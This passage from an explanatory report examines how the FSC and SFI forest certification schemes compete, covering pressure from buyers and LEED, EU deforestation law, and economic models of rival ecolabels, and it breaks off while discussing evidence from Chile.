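According to FSC US's *Forest Stewardship Council US Announces Revised Forest Stewardship Standard Approved* (2025), the new 10% minimum for conservation land amounts to more than 3.61 million acres (about 1.5 million hectares). FSC US also lists a new requirement on salvage logging after natural disasters on the Pacific Coast, and new provisions for assessing a forest's vulnerability, planning for it and monitoring the results. But the revision loosened the rules on monitoring and on exceptions to the regional limits. FSC's standard may have become more prescriptive again, but probably by less than in 2010.

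SFI also continued to expand its standard. Kadam counted 15 objectives in the 2015 version, and the 2022 version has 17. Some of the additions were apparently demanding, since SFI says companies gave up certificates over them. But at least one important performance requirement, the limit on average clearcut size, has not changed.

FSC probably didn't make most of its recent changes in response to SFI. In its comparison of the old and new standards, FSC US attributes each significant change to alignment with FSC's international rules, stakeholders' comments, or both. The alignment changes would probably have happened without SFI. Competition could still have influenced the changes made in response to comments, because a company that can switch to another label has more bargaining power when it asks FSC to relax a rule.

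A scheme can also become stricter because its own members compete with each other, as Jespersen and colleagues found in the palm oil industry. In 2009 a proposal to limit the clearing of forest and peatland almost led growers to walk out of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the main certification scheme. Campaigners then pressured leading companies, which competed for a better reputation and worked outside the scheme to help develop a stricter method of identifying forest. They also cooperated on tools for applying it. In 2018 the Roundtable adopted that method and banned new planting on peat, with relatively little resistance.

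Public consultation is a less reliable route to stricter rules. In *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, van der Ven (2022) studied 7,945 comments on eight standards for products such as farmed fish, cotton and jewellery, none of them for forestry. A matching change followed about 28% of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and 8% of those that asked for a stricter one. These figures depend heavily on one agricultural standard, which received 6,844 of the comments, but requests to weaken rules had the highest success rate at five of the six organisations.

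Industry's comments were no more likely to succeed than those of other groups, unless they asked for a weaker rule. Having environmental groups among a scheme's founders did little to change this. *A Comparison of Stakeholder Engagement Practices in Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (van der Ven, 2023) found that requests for weaker rules did better than other comments both in industry-sponsored schemes and in those founded jointly by companies and campaigners.

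If forestry works the same way, both FSC and SFI face pressure to soften their rules whenever they ask for comments. The final standard can still be stricter than the one it replaces, because people are commenting on a draft that may add rules. A scheme might propose ten new mandatory rules, drop four after complaints and still end up with six more than before. Both schemes could therefore have become more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016 even if most successful comments were requests to relax a rule.

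## How did buyers, builders and governments put pressure on the schemes?

Few shoppers know what a forest label means, and most couldn't name the company that grew the wood in their door or their tissues. Campaigners therefore target large buyers with brands to protect, such as DIY chains, which can ask hundreds of suppliers for certificates with a single decision. When campaigners criticise a buyer in public, the buyer asks its suppliers for certified wood, and the suppliers ask forest owners to get a certificate.

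The pressure buyers put on the schemes depends heavily on what they ask for. Asking for FSC wood supports FSC's rules, while asking for wood that meets a list of conditions gives every scheme a reason to meet them. If a buyer accepts any certificate, the forest owner can choose the scheme with the easiest requirements.

### Home Depot, Kleenex and the companies that own forests

The British DIY chain B&Q was the first big retailer to give preference to FSC wood. In the early 1990s campaigners were criticising its tropical hardwoods, and its wood buyer, Alan Knight, found 25 different environmental claims on products in its stores. Some suppliers couldn't name the country their timber came from. By 2002 B&Q was getting about 80% of its wood products from FSC-certified sources, but it had replaced its supplier base to do so. Knight said the company would probably never have started if it had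 known this.

In 1999, after protests, the American chain Home Depot announced that it would give preference to wood certified by FSC or an equivalent scheme, although its customers were not asking for such wood. Vendors offered whatever certified products they had, and after about six months, according to Ron Jarvis, the chain's merchandising vice president, the stores were stocked with "dust covered, slow moving items". Home Depot then asked the makers of its best-selling products to get certified.

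Home Depot bought 87% of its wood in the United States, where only about 3% of the available wood had FSC certification, so it couldn't have relied on FSC wood alone. But accepting equivalent schemes meant someone had to decide which schemes were equivalent, and Home Depot went on to co-sponsor the Meridian comparison of 2001. SFI had already introduced mandatory indicators for companies with outside audits in 2000, the year after Home Depot's announcement. The timing suggests that a large customer who was willing to accept SFI, but wanted evidence, helped to make it stricter. SFI's first outside audits, however, date from 1998, before the announcement.

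From 2004 to 2009 Greenpeace campaigned against Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex, over tissues made from trees in Canada's northern forest. It stopped when the company adopted a purchasing policy that favoured recycled fibre and FSC-certified wood. Jon Entine, who defended SFI in a 2013 article, accused the campaign groups ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance of bullying companies that didn't adopt FSC's label. By Entine's count, ForestEthics had persuaded at least 21 well-known brands, including Kimberly-Clark, Office Depot and the insurer Allstate, to phase out the SFI label.

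Campaigners had much less success with the companies that own or manage the forests. In *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006) used firm-level data to examine why direct pressure had not led American forestry companies to join FSC, although many European ones had. They concluded that the American companies preferred SFI because they had hostile relations with environmental groups and wanted to keep control over the institutions that governed them.

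FSC's voting rules help explain this reluctance. A timber company that joined FSC would have to follow rules that its critics could vote on and even block. A campaign could therefore convince a company that it needed a certificate while making FSC's certificate less attractive. A retailer has less to fear from FSC because it owns no forest and can change suppliers. But cost is another possible explanation, since SFI put fewer limits on logging and many customers accepted its certificate.

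### Too little FSC wood

Retailers' promises created more demand for FSC wood than forest owners could meet. In 2002 IKEA aimed for the FSC share of the wood it bought in each country to at least match FSC's share of that country's market, about half in Sweden but only 3% in the United States. IKEA also moved its suppliers up through four levels of requirements. At the second, a supplier needed a written plan to avoid illegal wood and wood from protected areas. At the top level, IKEA accepted only FSC certification.

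FSC responded to the shortage with its compromise on uncertified material, which it now calls controlled wood. It excludes the sources it considers worst. NRDC's *The World Needs Sustainable Forestry* (2016) lists four conditions: the wood must be legal, and the logging must not have harmed Indigenous communities, destroyed high-value forest or converted forest to another use. According to NRDC, SFI requires only that uncertified wood from North America not come from illegal sources. NRDC, an American environmental group and FSC member, took much of this comparison from ForestEthics, by then renamed Stand.

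Demand from buyers thus loosened an FSC rule as well as tightening SFI's. An FSC-labelled board may now contain wood from forests that no auditor has checked against FSC's full standard. But the rules on controlled wood place a few conditions on forests whose owners would never apply for a certificate.

### The fight over green buildings

The US Green Building Council (USGBC) runs LEED, a rating system in which buildings earn points for features such as low energy use. The first version, released in 2000, included a credit for wood from responsible forestry, and only FSC-certified wood qualified. According to Entine, hundreds of American cities require LEED standards, so the credit gave FSC an advantage in both public and private construction.

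Sierra Club's *Has Big Timber Finally Brought USGBC to Heel?* argues that LEED helped FSC's certified area in North America grow rapidly. FSC claimed that the LEED credit had directly encouraged conservation and responsible management on tens of millions of acres, according to BD+C's *Forest Stewardship Council critical of proposed LEED 2012 changes*. Yet by April 2016 only 1,677 new construction projects under the 2009 version of LEED, a small minority, had earned the credit, according to Green Building Advisor's *The LEED Pilot for Wood* (2016). The Sierra Club says architects also used LEED as a checklist for buildings they never registered, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of this.

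The timber industry lobbied USGBC to accept SFI. By the end of 2010, 12 governors and 79 members of the House of Representatives had sent USGBC letters supporting other schemes. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against SFI, says the members of Congress signed at SFI's request.

USGBC had meanwhile spent several years on a compromise, under which it would publish benchmarks and judge every scheme against them instead of naming one. BuildingGreen reported that under one draft, FSC would probably have received full credit, and SFI and the Canadian standard half credit each. SFI could then have earned more credit by changing specific rules. It had much less reason to change them under a credit that named only FSC.

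The proposal went to a ballot in October and November 2010, open to 965 people who had signed up to vote. According to Roberts, in *Not Enough Votes for LEED Certified Wood Benchmark*, 54% of them voted, 55% of those in favor and 42% against. Builder's *Proposed Wood-Certification Benchmarks for LEED Fail to Win Enough Support* reports that the proposal needed a two-thirds majority. With about 520 people voting, it fell roughly 60 votes short. The totals don't show how many opponents wanted to keep SFI out and how many thought the benchmarks treated it unfairly.

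After the vote, the dispute moved into state politics. In 2011 Maine decided that its state projects could use only rating systems that treated all forest certification schemes as equivalent, which ruled out LEED. Georgia took similar action. Maryland law barred government projects, and projects seeking tax incentives based on LEED, from pursuing LEED's wood credit. Green Globes, a competitor to LEED, recognised SFI.

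These measures let SFI's supporters threaten LEED with the loss of public construction, whether or not SFI protected old growth or limited clearcuts more strictly. In 2013 USGBC's members nevertheless approved a new version of LEED that recognised FSC but not SFI.

### The 2016 route

In April 2016 USGBC opened another way to earn the point, a trial credit called Legal Wood. Melton (2016), in *LEED Pilots Legal Wood, Expansion of Certified Wood*, describes a real gap that it addressed: LEED had never required builders to check where their uncertified timber came from. USGBC wanted to test a possible future ban on illegal wood. To earn the credit, a project had to meet three conditions:

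- All its wood came from legal sources.
- At least 70% of the wood, by cost, came from "responsible" sources.
- At least 50%, by cost, came from certified sources.

A technical standard defined the categories of legal, responsible and certified wood, and listed SFI, PEFC and FSC among the main certification programmes. *USGBC Pathway Encourages Environmentally Responsible Forest Management in LEED* explains that wood from a mill with SFI's fibre sourcing certificate counted as legal and responsible, while wood with a chain-of-custody certificate also counted as certified.

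For example, a project that used $100,000 of wood could qualify with $50,000 of SFI wood from a certified chain of custody, $20,000 of wood from a mill with a sourcing certificate and $30,000 of other legal wood. None of it had to be FSC wood, and much of the $20,000 of wood from the mill could come from woodlots that no auditor had visited.

The AF&PA welcomed the credit within 24 hours as equal treatment for all credible schemes. Sierra Club's *Environmental Groups Critique Legal Wood Pilot Credit* complained that USGBC's managers appeared to have pushed it through without properly consulting environmental groups or design professionals. In the post on Green Building Advisor, an environmental lawyer who opposed an FSC-only rule objected that the credit was not really about legality, because a builder who used only legal wood from uncertified forests could not earn the point.

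### What LEED rewards now

USGBC released the current version, LEED v5, in April 2025. The first public draft gave FSC more weight than SFI. The second draft treated the schemes equally, and SFI urged its certificate holders to send in supportive comments. In January 2026, USGBC decided to recognise all the schemes but give them different scores. In *U.S. Green Building Council Aligns LEED v5 to Sustainable Wood Certification Standards* (2026), it acknowledged that the schemes' requirements differ but said they all "offer solid protection against deforestation".

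For interior products, a builder multiplies each product's value by its score. The project earns a point if the total for a category, such as flooring, exceeds the original value of all the products in that category. The scores below are from FSC (2026) and SFI (2026). The last column is a calculation that assumes every other product in the category scores zero.

| Certificate | Score | Wood's share of the category's value needed for one point |
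|---|---|---|
| FSC 100% | 5 | More than 20% |
| FSC Mix | 4 | More than 25% |
| SFI or PEFC chain of custody | 3 | More than 33.3% |

If wood makes up 30% of the value of a project's flooring, only FSC wood earns the point. At 40%, either FSC or SFI wood earns it, so the builder gains nothing from FSC's higher score. Interior design projects can earn a second point in a category, but they need twice the share of wood, so FSC's advantage applies over a wider range. For structural products such as beams, a trial credit requires 15 products that each score at least 3, and both FSC and SFI wood qualify.

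The same scores reduce the incentive to choose FSC wood with no uncertified material, because an FSC Mix product gets four fifths of the top score. FSC advertises that Mix products are widely available.

USGBC can revise the scores between versions of LEED, which gives schemes a reason to improve their rules but also to keep lobbying USGBC. SFI is already seeking more recognition, citing its climate programme, its fibre sourcing standard and a label for products made entirely from certified wood. Builders can register new projects under the two previous versions of LEED until 30 June 2027.

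### The case for choice

SFI's supporters say buyers should accept several schemes. Entine argued that the LEED credit excluded three quarters of North America's certified wood and increased shipping emissions by encouraging builders to import timber. The Society of American Foresters said FSC's special status reinforced misconceptions about certification, and a machinists' union blamed that status for rural unemployment. Other rating systems and green building councils in Australia, Italy and Spain already accepted more than one scheme.

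Competition among schemes could also correct mistakes. A scheme that set a needlessly expensive rule would lose forest owners to its competitors, a pressure that a monopoly would not face. A study by Brooks Mendell and Amanda Hamsley Lang, published by EconoSTATS, a project at George Mason University, estimated the economic effects of an FSC monopoly. According to Timberbiz, a trade news site, the study found that applying FSC's rules across Oregon could eliminate more than 31,000 jobs and $6 million a year in harvest taxes, and that applying its plantation rules across Arkansas could eliminate up to 10,000 jobs. If American owners cut less timber, countries with weaker forestry rules might also cut more.

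Timberbiz does not name the study's funder. The best-known statements of the case have come from people close to the study or to its host. Entine was a fellow at George Mason, and Winegarden, an author of the study's foreword, defended it in The Daily Signal's *‘Big Green’ Lobby Wants to Cut 2 of 3 Forestry Oversight Branches*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, founded that outlet. SFI started with money from AF&PA. Winegarden replied to such points that environmental groups that favour FSC are often members of it. Dogwood's executive director did sit on an FSC board.

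The estimates assume that FSC's rules apply throughout a state. LEED could not have caused that, because an owner who loses one building credit can still sell uncertified or SFI-certified wood. The estimates also fit badly with Entine's claim that the schemes differ only slightly. If FSC would eliminate 31,000 jobs in Oregon and SFI would not, FSC must restrict logging far more. The risk that production moves abroad is a more serious argument, but it applies to any effective limit on logging, including a law.

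### Canadian companies threaten to leave

In Canada, companies could resist stricter FSC rules by turning to a competing scheme. FSC was moving towards stronger protection of intact forest landscapes, and industry groups said in 2016 that they would lose access to wood they needed. NRDC reported that the largest companies had begun to promote SFI, a rival scheme. FSC had to take the threat seriously because more than 50 million of its nearly 190 million certified hectares were in Canada.

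The FSC-certified area in Canada fell from 54.4 million hectares in December 2015 to 52.4 million in April 2016. This drop of less than 4% is small, and NRDC doesn't show how much of it was due to the dispute. Isman's Russian evidence, described earlier, is stronger because it compares concessions with and without intact forest. Owners' choices between labels depend heavily on whether their customers will accept the new label.

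In Canada, important customers gave companies reason to think they would accept schemes other than FSC. NRDC's *P&G and its Suppliers’ Words Undercut FSC* examines Procter & Gamble, which bought more than 500,000 tonnes of pulp a year from Canada's northern forest. The company said it preferred FSC. But after 67% of its shareholders demanded more action on forests, it stated in a filed report that all the schemes it relied on protected biodiversity, respected Indigenous rights and ensured no deforestation.

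NRDC asks why a supplier would choose FSC if it can use SFI and still receive public praise for responsible logging. This criticism is persuasive if P&G's preference for FSC has little effect on its orders, since a supplier gains only if P&G buys more FSC pulp as a result or pays more for it.

One of P&G's suppliers, Resolute Forest Products, said that both standards include requirements for Indigenous engagement and respect for rights. Both do cover these subjects, but only FSC requires consent where verified rights are at stake. Buyers who compare only the subjects that standards cover will miss such differences.

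### European law and the limits of a certificate

The European Union's deforestation regulation applies to wood whether or not it is certified, and also covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. Forest Policy's *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)* sets out the main conditions. A product must not come from land deforested or degraded after 31 December 2020, and its producers must have obeyed the laws of their country. A company must also file a due diligence statement taking responsibility for meeting both conditions.

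A company can use a certificate as evidence when it assesses the risk that its wood breaks these rules, but it must still do its own checks. If the certificate is wrong, the company may still face penalties, which Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025) says can include confiscation and fines linked to its turnover in the EU. Importers therefore have a reason to investigate certified wood themselves, whereas P&G's shareholders had to vote to demand that kind of scrutiny.

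The EU has postponed the regulation twice, each time by a year, and it is now due to apply from 30 December 2026. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* lists a later date, 30 June 2027, for some of the smallest businesses. According to Green Queen's *EU Confirms 2026 Deadline for Deforestation Regulation Amid US Pressure*, the Commission said in 2026 that it expected no further delay. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the December date at the end of October.

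The EU has also simplified the duties of companies further down the supply chain, which no longer have to file their own returns, though larger ones must register. They must keep details of their suppliers and business customers for five years. Chain-of-custody certificates already require some similar records, so companies certified under either scheme may find compliance easier.

The law is likely to affect how both schemes trace wood more than how their members log. It sets no maximum clearcut size and no width for stream buffers, so it gives FSC no advantage for being stricter on either. An importer can use FSC or SFI certificates as evidence if they help show where the wood came from and that it is legal.

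Britain plans a narrower rule. Defra's *The UK’s approach to deforestation regulations* (2026) proposes that businesses with a turnover above £1 million check whether their wood and other commodities comply with local laws, and keep data on the origin of these goods. The government expects to pass the legislation in 2027 and to move to a deforestation-free requirement later. Northern Ireland will follow the EU regulation.

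## What do economic models predict when an NGO label and an industry label compete?

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models competition between a strict NGO label and an industry label, using FSC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an example. In their model, adding an industry label can reduce the environmental benefit of certification, even if both labels are accurate and every buyer understands them. The industry label brings in companies that would otherwise have no label, but it can also attract companies that would otherwise have met the stricter standard.

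### Three companies and two labels

Suppose three timber companies with different costs can each earn either a strict label, which produces 10 units of environmental benefit per company, or a weak label, which produces 4.

| Company | Cost of the strict label | Cost of the weak label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 2.5 |

Buyers pay a premium of 7 for the strict label. If it is the only label, A gains 3 and B gains 1, but C stays out because it would lose 5. The total benefit is 20. The effect of adding the weak label depends on its premium.

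| Premium for the weak label | Companies with the strict label | Companies with the weak label | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A and B | None | 20 |
| 2.8 | A and B | C | 24 |
| 3.5 | A | B and C | 18 |
| 5 | None | A, B and C | 12 |

If the weak label's premium is 5, A gains 4 from it instead of 3 from the strict label, and B gains 3 instead of 1. Both switch to the weak label, C adopts it too, and the benefit falls to 12 although every company now has a label. If the premium is 2.8, A would gain only 1.8 from the weak label and B only 0.8, so both keep the strict one. C gains 0.3 by adopting the weak label, and the benefit rises to 24.

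Each company that switches from the strict label to the weak one reduces the environmental benefit by 6 units, and each newcomer to certification adds 4. The weak label therefore helps only if fewer than 40% of its members would otherwise have taken the strict one. That threshold is the weak label's benefit divided by the strict label's (4/10), and the same rule applies to any two labels as long as the strict standard doesn't change.

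### How the schemes choose their standards

In Fischer and Lyon's model, an NGO and an industry association each choose one standard, s, the amount of environmental improvement a company must make to earn its label. Each company then decides which label to earn, if any. Buyers pay a price p(s) that rises with the standard, but by less and less. Buyers can't see improvements without a label, so unlabelled products sell for p(0).

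A company's cost per unit of improvement is θ, so meeting the standard costs it θ × s. If there is only one label, the company joins if θ is below

[p(s) − p(0)] / s.

The NGO maximises total improvement, which is the standard multiplied by the number of companies that meet it. A stricter standard gets more improvement from each certified company but drives some companies away. The association maximises the profits of the whole industry, so it tightens its standard only until the extra price equals the average extra cost to certified companies. Fischer and Lyon proved that, for most common distributions of costs, when there is only one label, an NGO sets a stricter standard than an association would.

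When both labels exist and the NGO's is stricter, a company chooses the NGO's if θ is below

[p(strict) − p(weak)] / (strict − weak).

The NGO's label attracts the companies with the lowest costs. The industry association is left with members whose costs are higher on average, so it sets a weaker standard than it would if its label were the only one. The NGO may loosen its own standard to win companies back, or tighten it to get more from those that remain.

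Fischer and Lyon work through a case in which companies' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and the premium is the natural logarithm of 1 + s.

| Labels on offer | Standard | Premium | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO label alone | 9.00 | 2.30 | 15.6% |
| Industry label alone | 2.16 | 1.15 | 43.2% |
| NGO label, with a rival | 9.00 | 2.30 | 8.4% |
| Industry label, with a rival | 1.53 | 0.93 | 42.3% |

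Multiplying each label's standard by the share of companies that adopt it gives about 140 units of environmental improvement per 100 companies for the NGO label alone and 94 for the industry label alone. The two together also give 140. Adding the industry label to the NGO label raises the share of companies with a label from 16% to 51%. However, about 7 companies in every 100 switch from the strict label to the weak one, which reduces improvement by 7.5 units each and offsets the 1.5 units added by each of the 35 newcomers.

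### When a second label helps

The gains and losses cancel exactly only because costs are evenly spread. Fischer and Lyon also simulated other distributions. In every simulation, the association loosened its standard, more companies earned a label, and industry profits rose. The environmental benefit rose in some simulations and fell in others, including every one in which the NGO also loosened its standard.

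Competition between labels helped most when only a few companies could improve cheaply. In that case, an NGO on its own has to choose between a strict label for a few companies and a looser one for many, and a second label makes this trade-off less severe. If most companies have low costs, a single strict label can cover much of the industry, and a weaker label mainly draws members away from it.

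The effect of an industry label also depends on how much more buyers pay for a stricter standard. In one simulation, buyers paid a high premium for a small improvement but little more for further improvement. When the industry label appeared, the share of companies with the NGO's label fell from 80% to 20%, the NGO loosened its standard, and the environmental benefit fell sharply. In another simulation, the premium rose more steadily with the standard. The NGO's share fell from 16% to 5%, but the NGO tightened its standard and the total benefit rose.

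A retailer that accepts any certificate creates conditions like those in the harmful simulation, because it pays nothing for going beyond the easiest standard.

### Labels with several tiers

A scheme could offer both a strict label and a popular one, much as LEED certifies buildings as silver, gold or platinum. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) studies this option in a model with low-cost and high-cost companies and with buyers who differ in how much they will pay for greener products.

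To stop low-cost companies from dropping to the lower tier, the scheme has to weaken the upper tier. In the model, the two standards can't add up to more than the strictest standard that low-cost companies would accept if it were the only one.

If this limit is 10, a lower tier of 3 forces the upper tier down to 7. With six low-cost companies and four high-cost ones, a single strict label produces 60 units of benefit (6 × 10) and two tiers produce 54 (6 × 7 + 4 × 3). With four low-cost companies and six high-cost ones, the single label produces 40 (4 × 10) and two tiers produce 46 (4 × 7 + 6 × 3). An NGO without a rival should therefore add a lower tier only if high-cost companies outnumber low-cost ones.

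If an NGO and an association both offer tiers, the model has only one stable outcome: both offer the same two standards, each of which maximises the profits of one group of companies. The NGO can't keep low-cost companies at a stricter level because the association offers them the level they prefer. Competition from the NGO still stops the association from weakening the lower tier further, or dropping it, to protect prices in the upper one. The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), adds that this outcome still holds when new producers can enter the market. The outcome gives less environmental protection than an NGO label alone.

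Forest certification does not fit this model well, because neither FSC nor SFI certifies forests at several levels. FSC's controlled wood and SFI's fibre sourcing standard work a little like lower tiers, but both mainly regulate what a buyer of wood may accept. Fischer and Lyon suggest that schemes may avoid tiers because tiers confuse shoppers, cost more to run or complicate campaigners' demands.

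### Buyers who can't tell the labels apart

If buyers can't tell which label is stricter, they have no reason to pay more for the stricter one. In the three-company example, no company would then choose the strict label, because it costs each of them more than the weak one and earns the same premium.

Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018), in *But What Does it Mean?*, modelled buyers who can find out what the labels mean only with some effort. Buyers who don't make that effort pick a label at random and on average get a product halfway between the two. Only buyers who care a lot about the environment check.

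When buyers find it difficult to check labels, the sellers with the weak and strict labels charge the same price and share the confused buyers. Buyers who care little about the environment choose an unlabelled product. If checking becomes slightly easier, more buyers seek out the strict label and its seller raises the price. The other seller does the same, some buyers go back to unlabelled products, and total environmental damage rises. A larger improvement reduces damage, because the seller with the weak label then does better by cutting its price, and every buyer chooses a labelled product.

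Heyes and colleagues treat the two standards as fixed, so their model can't show whether confusion would lead a scheme to weaken its rules. But it explains how an information campaign could backfire if it reached only a few more buyers.

Evidence from other products suggests that many shoppers are confused about what environmental labels mean. Heyes and colleagues cite a Dutch test in which 9% to 91% of the people who recognised a label understood it at least adequately, depending on the label. FSC reports that recognition of its label increased by 5% across 50 countries in 2025, but someone can recognise the logo without knowing how FSC's rules differ from SFI's.

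Large buyers can more easily find out how the labels differ. Home Depot helped to pay for a comparison of the two standards, and the Green Building Council gives them different scores. The assumption that buyers understand the labels is therefore more realistic for a retailer or an architect than for someone buying tissues. But knowing the difference has little effect if a buyer accepts all the schemes, as Procter & Gamble did.

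### Shopping for a lenient certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models the choice of certifier from the applicant's side. An applicant first chooses among certifiers, some more sympathetic to applicants than others. The certifier examines the product and may endorse it, refuse it or demand changes. Customers then decide whether to buy. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but customers value its approval more.

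Suppose a tough certifier approves half of all applicants and its approval adds $100,000 to sales, while a lenient one approves 90% and adds $40,000. Applying to the tough certifier is worth $50,000 on average and applying to the lenient one $36,000, so the company chooses the tough one. A company that customers already trust might gain $110,000 from tough approval and $80,000 from lenient approval. The averages are then $55,000 and $72,000, so it would choose the lenient certifier. Lerner and Tirole likewise found that owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. Choosing a lenient certifier therefore doesn't prove that a company is hiding poor practices.

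Forest owners choose a certification scheme and then an audit firm. Customers can see from the label which scheme an owner chose, so a stricter scheme can bring more sales. Few customers know which firm did the audit, so an owner gains little from hiring a strict one. This fits Isman's estimate that owners of FSC-certified forests would pay more for a lenient auditor.

### Are the premiums real?

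Most of these models assume that buyers will pay more for labelled wood. Cai and Aguilar (2013), in *Meta-analysis of consumer's willingness-to-pay premiums for certified wood products*, examined 19 studies and found estimates in the literature of the premium people say they would pay ranging from 1.0% to 39.3%. But these studies asked people about their preferences, so respondents could name a generous figure without having to pay it.

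Actual sales suggest a much smaller premium. Yamamoto, Takeuchi and Shinkuma (2014), in *Is there a price premium for certified wood?*, analysed more than 38,000 log sales in Shizuoka, Japan, and found that certified logs earned 1.4% more. With that premium, an owner would have to sell about $530,000 of logs a year to cover the median FSC audit fee of $7,400, before paying for any change in logging. The comparison is rough because the logs come from one Japanese prefecture and the audit fees from many countries.

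*Are There Price Premiums for Certified Wood?*, an earlier version of the paper, found that the premium was largest for small logs and attributed this to demand from pulp and paper manufacturers. If this is right, the premium came from companies that had to satisfy their own customers. FSC says that tropical companies and small and medium producers typically receive the largest premiums. It has an interest in advertising premiums, but higher premiums for specialised products would be consistent with the low average in Shizuoka.

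Many owners seem to certify more for access to customers than for a higher price. The models can partly account for this, because losing a customer has the same effect as a lower price for uncertified wood. But the value of access can change suddenly when one large retailer rewrites its policy, whereas Fischer and Lyon assume that the premium rises smoothly with the standard.

### Owners who hold both certificates

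Fischer and Lyon also assume that each company uses at most one label, but many forests have both FSC and PEFC certificates. PEFC estimated the area with both at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020. The later estimate for mid-2023 is 63 million hectares, which is still more than a third of the area FSC now certifies.

A forest owner with both certificates still has to meet FSC's rules, so the second label doesn't reduce the environmental benefit. Double certification also suggests that some customers accept only one of the labels, since an owner would otherwise have little reason to pay for two audits. The risk is that an owner with both can later drop the stricter one and still sell certified wood.

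Many German forests, particularly state forests, have both certificates. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator sustainable forestry*, the indicator fell by almost four percentage points in 2024, largely because the state of Hesse decided to withdraw more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from FSC.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The prediction that an NGO sets the stricter standard fits forestry. FSC limits clearcuts more tightly in some regions, and in 2016 it had more mandatory rules than SFI. This only weakly supports the model, because almost any theory of the two schemes would predict the same.

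The prediction that competition weakens the industry's standard is harder to reconcile with the record, because SFI became much stricter in its first decade. But the model compares a market with one label to a market with two, and nobody can observe how strict SFI would have been without FSC. The model also leaves out campaigns against the industry label, which Fischer and Lyon suggest adding in future work.

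Campaigns could change the result. In the three-company example, if a campaign cut the weak label's premium from 5 to 2.8, A and B would return to the strict label and the benefit would double from 12 to 24. If the campaign pushed the premium below 2.5, C would drop out and the benefit would fall to 20. Campaigners do best if they make the weak label less attractive to companies that could meet the strict standard but still worthwhile for those that couldn't. SFI could also respond by improving its rules.

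The model can also produce the upward divergence that researchers measured between 2008 and 2016. If the NGO raised its standard from 9 to 12 because of new scientific evidence, in the case with evenly spread costs, the association's best response under Fischer and Lyon's formula would be to raise its own from 1.53 to about 1.73. Both standards would become stricter, and the gap between them would widen. But the researchers counted mandatory rules, while s measures environmental improvement, so the match is suggestive at best.

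Fischer and Lyon's 2014 and 2016 models make different predictions about industry profits. In the 2014 model, the industry always earns more with both labels than with its own alone. In the 2016 model, this never happens in a stable outcome when each side offers a single label. One difference is that the later model treats the two labelled products as substitutes, so the price of one affects demand for the other.

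The 2016 paper also suggested that competing labels might eventually converge on business-led standards, and that companies and campaigners might then run a single label together. FSC and SFI have not merged, and their written rules had moved further apart by 2016.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, tested Lerner and Tirole's theory more directly, though on bodies that set technical standards rather than in forestry. As the theory predicts, bodies that favoured the sponsors of a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, and sponsors with better standards tended to choose bodies that favoured sponsors more. One of the expected relationships was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from, as forest owners do in North America.

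Heyes and colleagues predict that confused buyers will pay about the same premium for different labels. Testing this for wood would require comparing the prices of similar products that carry different labels, but the Japanese study compared certified logs with conventional ones.

Fischer and Lyon's main question, whether a second label helps the environment, also remains untested. They say a test would need a large database on labels, with evidence of how costs vary between companies and how much each label changes what companies do. For forestry, the most important missing figure is the share of SFI's land that FSC would otherwise have certified. American companies' hostility to environmental groups suggests that much of this land would have gone without FSC certification, but Canadian companies' threats to leave FSC suggest that the share is not negligible.

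## Do certified forests fare better, and have the labels' claims stood up?

Researchers have found that certification reduced the clearing of natural forest in some countries, such as Chile, but had no detectable effect in others, such as Mexico. In Chile, FSC did better than an industry-created scheme. In Sweden, neither kind of scheme made a measurable difference. Almost nobody has tested SFI's effect on forests. Complaints about the labels' claims have not led to a formal ruling in Canada or Britain, although PEFC's British branch withdrew several claims in 2026.

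### Why a simple comparison misleads

An owner who already leaves wide stream buffers and keeps good records can pass an audit cheaply, while one who is clearing natural forest can't. Well-run forests are therefore more likely to seek certificates, a problem researchers call self-selection. If certified forests are in better condition than others, they may have been so before certification. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, knew of only six quantitative studies that tried to correct for self-selection. Studies that ignored it generally reached more optimistic conclusions.

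An invented example shows how much the correction can matter. The figures are the share of natural forest that owners clear each year.

| Land | Before certification | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 1.0% | 0.6% | −0.4 points |
| Uncertified | 3.0% | 2.8% | −0.2 points |

The best estimate is that certification reduced clearing by 0.2 points. Clearing fell by 0.4 points on the certified land, but it also fell by 0.2 points on the uncertified land, perhaps because timber prices dropped. Comparing the two groups only after certification would overstate the effect at 2.2 points, because 2.0 points of that gap existed beforehand.

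This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, including unmeasured ones such as a more careful manager. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, which is doubtful if one group is remote mountain forest and the other is woods beside a growing town.

Matching makes the assumption more plausible. Researchers use features such as soil, slope and distance to a city to estimate how likely each property was to join a scheme, then compare participating properties with others that were about as likely to join but did not. If a company hires a new chief forester who stops the clearing and applies for a certificate in the same year, even the two methods together can't separate the effect of the certificate from that of the forester.

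### Chile: FSC, an industry scheme and a moratorium

By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation in Chile was the conversion of natural forest to pine and eucalyptus plantations. Companies then joined three arrangements that prohibited such conversion. Two of these were FSC and CERTFOR, a national scheme that the main forestry trade association developed with several quasi-governmental agencies and that PEFC later endorsed.

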